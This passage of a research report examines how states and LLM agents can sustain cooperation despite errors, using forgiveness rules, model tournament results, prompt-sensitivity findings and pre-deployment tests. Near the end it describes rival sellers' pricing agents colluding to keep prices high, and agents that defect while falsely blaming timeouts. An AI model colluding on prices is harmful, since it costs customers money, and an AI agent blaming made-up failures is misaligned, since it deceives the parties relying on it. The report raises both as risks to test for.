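Gan also works out when monitoring can deter a secret advance at a price both countries will pay. In the model, true findings arrive at an average rate of m per month while one side cheats. If a finding arrives within the response window of w months, the other side restarts development and the cheater gets P. If not, the cheater gets T. The chance of being caught in time is 1 − e^(−mw), and compliance is worthwhile if that chance is at least (T − R)/(T − P). The minimum rate is therefore:

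m = ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w

A country will pay no more for monitoring than R − P, where R is its payoff from mutual restraint and P is its payoff from a race. Both conditions have to hold for both countries.

Gan's example uses T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. With these payoffs, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating. That requires 0.032 findings a month when the window is 12 months. At the assumed monitoring cost, neither country will pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, so the agreement needs a window of at least 6.9 months. The follower's window falls to that length in month 18.9. Halving the monitoring cost would extend cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement at the original cost. The payoffs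 and costs are illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts.

The threat to restart must also be credible. In a version with an 80% risk of catastrophe from a race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then last only until month 10.4.

Every finding in the model is true, but Gan acknowledges that false findings could make cooperation harder. If some findings were false, a government that restarted development after every finding would sometimes stop cooperating with a partner that had complied. Forgiveness would reduce that risk but require more monitoring. If a government ignored 30% of findings at random, monitoring would have to be about 1.4 times as intense to deter the same cheating. By a rough extension of the same figures, the last date for cooperation would then be about month 7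 instead of month 18.9.

### Consulting before retaliating

Asking the other side to explain a finding can clear up false alarms more often than it excuses real violations. Suppose that consultation clears up 60% of false alarms, but that a cheater explains away 10% of real findings. With strong verification, the false alarm rate a falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the detection rate d falls from 0.8 to 0.72. Restraint then rises from 80% to 93% under TFT, and from 93% to 97% under GTFT with g = 0.3.

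Consultation has to be quick. In Gan's example, a one-month delay before a country can restart development moves the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Daley recommends a rapid challenge process followed by graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access.

The United States and China have agreed on an AI incident channel that could become part of such a process. The US proposed an AI incident alert system in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), and Presidents Trump and Xi approved a channel at their summit later that month (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed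 on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The channel's announced purpose is to warn the other side of serious incidents, not to settle disputes about compliance. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. To support a rule like GTFT, the channel would need a deadline for answering a challenge and an agreed response to an unsatisfactory answer.

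### Where reciprocity may fail

Reciprocity works only if the injured side can still respond. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that states usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which a lasting and decisive AI advantage could end, though they are unsure such an advantage is possible. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, yet the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after it restarts. One violation might still be decisive, so forgiveness should depend on the stakes. A government can forgive a late declaration or an inventory mismatch, but it should respond to strong evidence of a training run that might decide the race.

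Katzke and Futerman (2024) question whether the prisoner's dilemma applies in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. If they are right, states are less tempted to cheat, but false alarms are more dangerous because fear of the other side's program could start the race.

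A cheater might also dismiss a real finding as a false alarm. This excuse becomes less believable as findings accumulate. With strong verification, six periods of compliance produce an average of 0.3 alarms, while six periods of cheating produce 4.8. With moderate verification, the averages are 0.6 and 3. GTFT responds only to the latest finding, so a government using it should keep a running count and stop forgiving when there are far more alarms than errors can explain.

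Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) is risky here because it does poorly against persistent defectors. With imperfect detection, a WSLS government facing a permanent racer shows restraint half the time, which gives the racer 1.5c a period. Two WSLS governments with strong verification show restraint 82% of the time and earn 1.64c each, so permanent racing is only slightly less profitable. With moderate verification, they show restraint 59% of the time and earn 1.17c each, so permanent racing is more profitable.

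Better verification may require more access than a government will grant. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections reliable enough to reveal cheating can also expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Between the world wars, for example, the most successful arms limits covered large warships, which states could count through espionage without inspections.

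Their model allows for missed violations but not false alarms, yet one of their cases shows how fear of inspection can create suspicion. Iraq had no weapons to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Refusing to admit inspectors is a reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence of a violation.

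Privacy-preserving verification might ease the conflict. Daley wants monitoring systems to reveal whether a party complied and as little else as possible, and to let that party check what inspectors collected. No one yet knows whether this can work against a determined state. In the worked example, if the permitted access leaves d − a below 0.35, a government cannot make the agreement hold by changing how often it forgives.

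## Making AI agents cooperate when actions and messages go wrong

Two companies might each deploy an LLM agent, a program that acts through a large language model, to trade data or computing time with the other's agent every day. An agent cooperates when it delivers what the companies agreed on, and defects when it withholds the delivery or sends something worse. Deliveries sometimes fail even though neither agent chose to defect.

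If A's agent calls a software tool to send a file and the call fails, and both sides can see that nothing was sent, this is an implementation error. If A's agent sends the file but the message gets lost, B sees a defection even though A cooperated, which is a perception error. It is also a perception error if B's agent misreads the intention behind a message, for example by taking a question about the price as a refusal to deliver.

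Developers have some control over which errors occur. Delivery receipts and a log that both agents can read turn many perception errors into implementation errors, which makes contrite tit-for-tat usable. Automatic retries make failures rarer. The usual calculations for GTFT and WSLS assume independent errors, but one outage can spoil fifty deliveries in a row. The simplest remedy is to count the whole outage as one failed round.

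Many agents also take turns, with one making a request and the other answering. Win-stay lose-shift does not correct errors in that case, so generous tit-for-tat is the safer default.

### Coding the rule or relying on the model

A developer can put the rule in ordinary code. The model reads messages and prepares deliveries, while a short program records each round as cooperation or defection and decides whether the agent delivers next time. The forgiveness probability g then stays at the value the developer set, even if the developer switches to a new model. The program still needs a judgment about whether a late or careless delivery counts as a defection, and if the model makes that judgment, its mistakes become perception errors.

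The alternative is to describe the situation to the model every round and let it choose. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tried an approach between the two in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They had models write complete strategies in plain language and then had a model turn these into Python code, which people can read and test before deploying it. They also cited earlier research in which models choosing one move at a time missed simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves.

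### Strategies written by models, with 10% of moves flipped

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated that experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three companies have released newer models since. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. The default prompt described the game directly. The prose prompt presented it as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and the self-critique prompt had the model criticize and rewrite its default strategy. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and in the noisy condition each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

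The strategies then competed in a simulated evolution called a Moran process. Twelve players, each aggressive, cooperative or neutral, all played one another, drawing a random strategy of their type for each match. The simulation then replaced a randomly chosen player with a copy of another, chosen with probability proportional to its score, and repeated this until only one type remained. Each condition had 500 runs, and the table shows how many the aggressive type won when the population started with four of each type, first without noise and then with it.

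| Model | Default prompt | Prose prompt | Self-critique prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 24% | 5% → 28% | 23% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% → 20% | 24% → 40% | 21% → 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% → 31% | 19% → 36% | 27% → 32% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% → 14% | 12% → 31% | 4% → 25% |

Noise helped the aggressive strategies in all twelve comparisons. In nine of them, however, it only reduced their disadvantage, and the aggressive type still won less than a third of the runs, the share each type would win if scores made no difference.

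In another set of runs, eight of the twelve players started as aggressive, so by chance aggressive players would have won 67% of the time. They won between 12% and 65% of runs without noise, and between 52% and 77% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's default strategies had the lowest share of aggressive wins without noise, but noise raised that share from 12% to 60%. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the prose and self-critique prompts, ended clearly above 67%. Zúñiga Bolívar recommends starting noisy systems with a non-aggressive majority or building in a mechanism that tolerates errors.

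The payoffs that Willis and colleagues recorded for two older models help explain the pattern. With the default prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies averaged 2.99 against each other without noise and only 2.07 with it. ChatGPT-4o's fell from 3.00 to 2.62. Two GTFT players with g = 1/3 average 2.74 at that error rate, about a third more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperative strategies, and GTFT takes only a few lines of code. Describing the game as a real situation raised Claude's average with noise to 2.51 and ChatGPT-4o's to 2.74.

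Willis and colleagues suggest that noise lets aggression pass for accident, which makes retaliation harder to justify. That may be part of the explanation, but even with noise, aggressive strategies did no better than cooperative ones against any type of opponent. Noise did reduce the penalty for aggression. Against a cooperative opponent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's aggressive strategies earned 1.57 less than its cooperative ones without noise, and 0.62 less with it. In a population of only twelve, a smaller penalty leaves more of the outcome to chance.

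Newer models may handle noise better than older ones. Noise cut the share of runs won by cooperative strategies by an average of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference is not statistically significant. The results also come from only one set of 75 strategies for each model and prompt. Each company's own model wrote the code, so differences between companies may partly reflect coding skill.

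### How the two rules fared against language models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested GTFT, with g = 0.1, and WSLS against models that chose each move as they went. Six of their tournaments began with two copies each of ten programmed rules, one OpenAI model and one Google model. After each phase, higher-scoring players could gain copies at the expense of the others. The older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

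| Models | Chance that a match ends after each round | Final copies of GTFT | Final copies of WSLS | Most numerous player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2 | 6 | WSLS (6) |
| Older | 25% | 2 | 2 | TFT (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 2 | 2 | A rule that guesses the opponent's strategy (7) |
| Newer | 25% | 2 | 2 | None (no change) |
| Newer | 75% | 0 | 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer, with a random player re-added | 10% | 4 | 3 | GTFT and the guessing rule (4 each) |

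Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) and win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) both survived wherever matches were likely to continue, and both died out when most matches ended after one round. WSLS's success seemed to depend on its opponents. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, WSLS tripled in number against the older models but gained no copies in the ordinary tournament against the newer ones. When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept reintroducing a player that moved at random, WSLS gained one copy and GTFT gained two, which was GTFT's best result.

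That player was the only source of noise, so these tournaments are weak evidence about recovery from errors. Even the longer matches averaged only about nine rounds, and each tournament took place once.

The models varied widely in how forgiving they were. Payne and Alloui-Cros measured how often each one cooperated right after the other player had exploited it, which is roughly comparable to g. In the tournament with newer models and a 10% ending chance, the rate was 15.5% for GPT-4o mini and 3.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a seventh tournament, where most players were language models, GPT-4o mini's rate was 47.3%. Claude 3 Haiku's was 62.6%, nearly twice the GTFT ceiling of 1/3 at these payoffs. A developer who leaves forgiveness to the model therefore cannot count on g being stable or staying below that ceiling.

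In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, made different mistakes depending on their training. Those tuned to follow instructions often failed to retaliate and were easy to exploit, while those trained to reason at length tended to favor immediate payoffs. Briefly reminding the reasoning models to maximize their total payoff over all rounds made several of them reciprocate more.

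### Misjudging a partner after a betrayal

Retaliation can also lead a model to the wrong conclusion about its partner. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model played 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five programmed opponents. The best response to tit-for-tat was to cooperate, but the model's average probability of defecting against that opponent rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten.

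The prompt showed only the ten most recent rounds. As mutual defections filled that history, the model increasingly classified TFT as a permanent defector. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong classification, it had reached the right one earlier in the same chain of reasoning. It rarely corrected a wrong answer once it had settled on one. Reasoning made it play worse against TFT, lowering its probability of choosing the best move from 0.71 to 0.35.

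Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested only one mid-sized model and did not inject errors, but their result shows one way cooperation can stay broken after a single defection, whether deliberate or accidental. Developers can guard against this by keeping a longer record outside the prompt. The most useful figure is how often the partner cooperated after the agent cooperated, because it is high for a tit-for-tat partner and zero for a permanent defector.

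### Small changes to the prompt

How often a model cooperates can depend on details that look irrelevant. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model play ten rounds. They gave each copy a description telling it to act strategically and maximize its payoff, and varied only the layout of that description. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the description was a plain paragraph and 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. Its average payoff was 1.48 points a round lower with the list.

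Changing the layout moved cooperation by up to 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Rewording the game moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points, and changing how the prompt presented past rounds moved it by up to 6.2. The same team's paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reported a 76-point shift for GPT-5.2 and only a 1-point shift for another model from the same change. It is an earlier version of the same research, so it does not independently confirm the result.

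Testing against programmed opponents can hide this sensitivity. Switching from a paragraph to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies, but by 75 points against a copy of itself. A hard-coded rule avoids the problem as long as the model does not also judge the partner's moves.

### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Repeated play between fixed partners is one way to support cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with three others in *CoopEval*, using six language models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They scaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the score after a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

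| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single encounter, no support | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: new partners, each with a visible record | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation that also shows the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation: a third party moves for agents that delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
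| Contracts: payments between agents that depend on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Changing partners every round cut the score from 0.59 to 0.32, even though agents could see how a new partner had behaved. Giving agents more information made the results worse. Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round, but they didn't reliably reward good behavior. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet.

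Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* treats the ranking as provisional because the study tested only one or two versions of each arrangement. Agents could propose and vote on mediators and contracts, but the reputation systems gave them no shared standard for judging a record, so a different design could change the order.

CoopEval did not include errors, which would probably affect each arrangement differently. Under a reputation system, one false report of a defection could lead every later partner to defect against an honest agent. A contract limits the harm better. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, and that an automatic check catches 80% of defections but wrongly flags 2% of honest deliveries. A fine of about 2.6 points, paid to the other agent, would then deter defection. Each honest agent pays about 0.05 points a round in mistaken fines and receives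 the same amount on average, so the pair loses nothing and avoids a cycle of retaliation. This requires enforceable payments and a check that neither agent can manipulate, since each would gain from accusing the other.

### Testing agents before deployment

Tests should use the complete agent, with the prompt, memory format and tools it will have when deployed. Two copies should first play without errors until cooperation is steady. The tester then injects one error at a time: a tool call that visibly fails, a delivery that the sender's log records but the recipient never sees, and an ambiguous message the recipient is likely to misread. After each error, the tester counts the rounds until both agents cooperate again and checks that cooperation lasts.

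The table gives benchmarks for two agents that follow the same rule and move simultaneously, with no further errors. A count of 1 means both cooperate in the round after the error.

| Rule | Rounds to recovery after a visible failure | Rounds to recovery after a lost or misread message |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | No recovery | No recovery |
| GTFT, g = 0.1 | 10 on average | 10 on average |
| GTFT, g = 1/3 | 3 on average | 3 on average |
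| WSLS | 2 | 3 |
| Contrite TFT | 2 | No recovery |

Even when the average recovery is short, some runs of retaliation can be long. With a forgiveness rate of g = 1/3, 95% of recoveries should take no more than eight rounds, but with g = 0.1 the same share can take up to 29. If the model makes the decisions, the tester should also estimate how often it actually forgives. About 100 moves made just after a partner's defection will usually give an estimate within 9 percentage points of the true rate, which is enough to tell 0.1 from 1/3.

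Software can help identify the rule an agent follows. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognize tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift, permanent defection and unconditional cooperation from sequences with up to 5% errors, then applied the best classifier to language models. A model may follow none of these rules, so a low-confidence match is a reason to examine its moves more closely.

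The agent should next be tested against a permanent defector. It passes if the defector earns less than it would have earned by cooperating, as happens against GTFT when g is below the ceiling. The agent's own loss also matters, because an agent that keeps forgiving a partner that never cooperates needs a point at which it stops dealing with that partner.

A harder opponent cooperates most of the time but occasionally defects on purpose and blames a timeout. If the agent accepts the excuse, the cheater gains 2 extra points from each such defection and the agent loses 3. An agent playing GTFT ignores the excuse, so with g = 0.1 the cheater loses an average of 0.7 points each time.

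An agent that accepts excuses should limit how many it accepts. Suppose honest partners fail in 2% of rounds, and the agent stops accepting excuses at the tenth failure in 200 rounds. An honest partner would reach that limit less than 1% of the time, and a partner failing in 10% of rounds would almost always reach it. But a cheater that kept its total failure rate to 5% would stay under the limit nearly half the time. Logs that the partner cannot edit are therefore better evidence than a count of failures. The count should also give more weight to valuable deliveries, or a cheater could falsely claim timeouts only on those.

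The tester should repeat all of this with the same instructions formatted in several ways, and again whenever the model changes. Ye and colleagues used 30 runs per condition, which was enough to detect the large shifts they found.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

An agent can pass all of these tests and still do harm. The pricing agents of two rival sellers, for example, could cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. Under TFT, one mistaken discount might set off a long series of price cuts that benefits customers. GTFT would end the cuts within a few rounds and restore the high price.

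Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms for cooperation can support such collusion, and Tewolde argues that evaluations should cover who benefits and who loses. When agents represent competitors, the tester should therefore measure the prices customers pay as well as how quickly the agents recover. If prices rise as the agents recover faster, the developer should stop the agents from basing their prices on each other's past moves.
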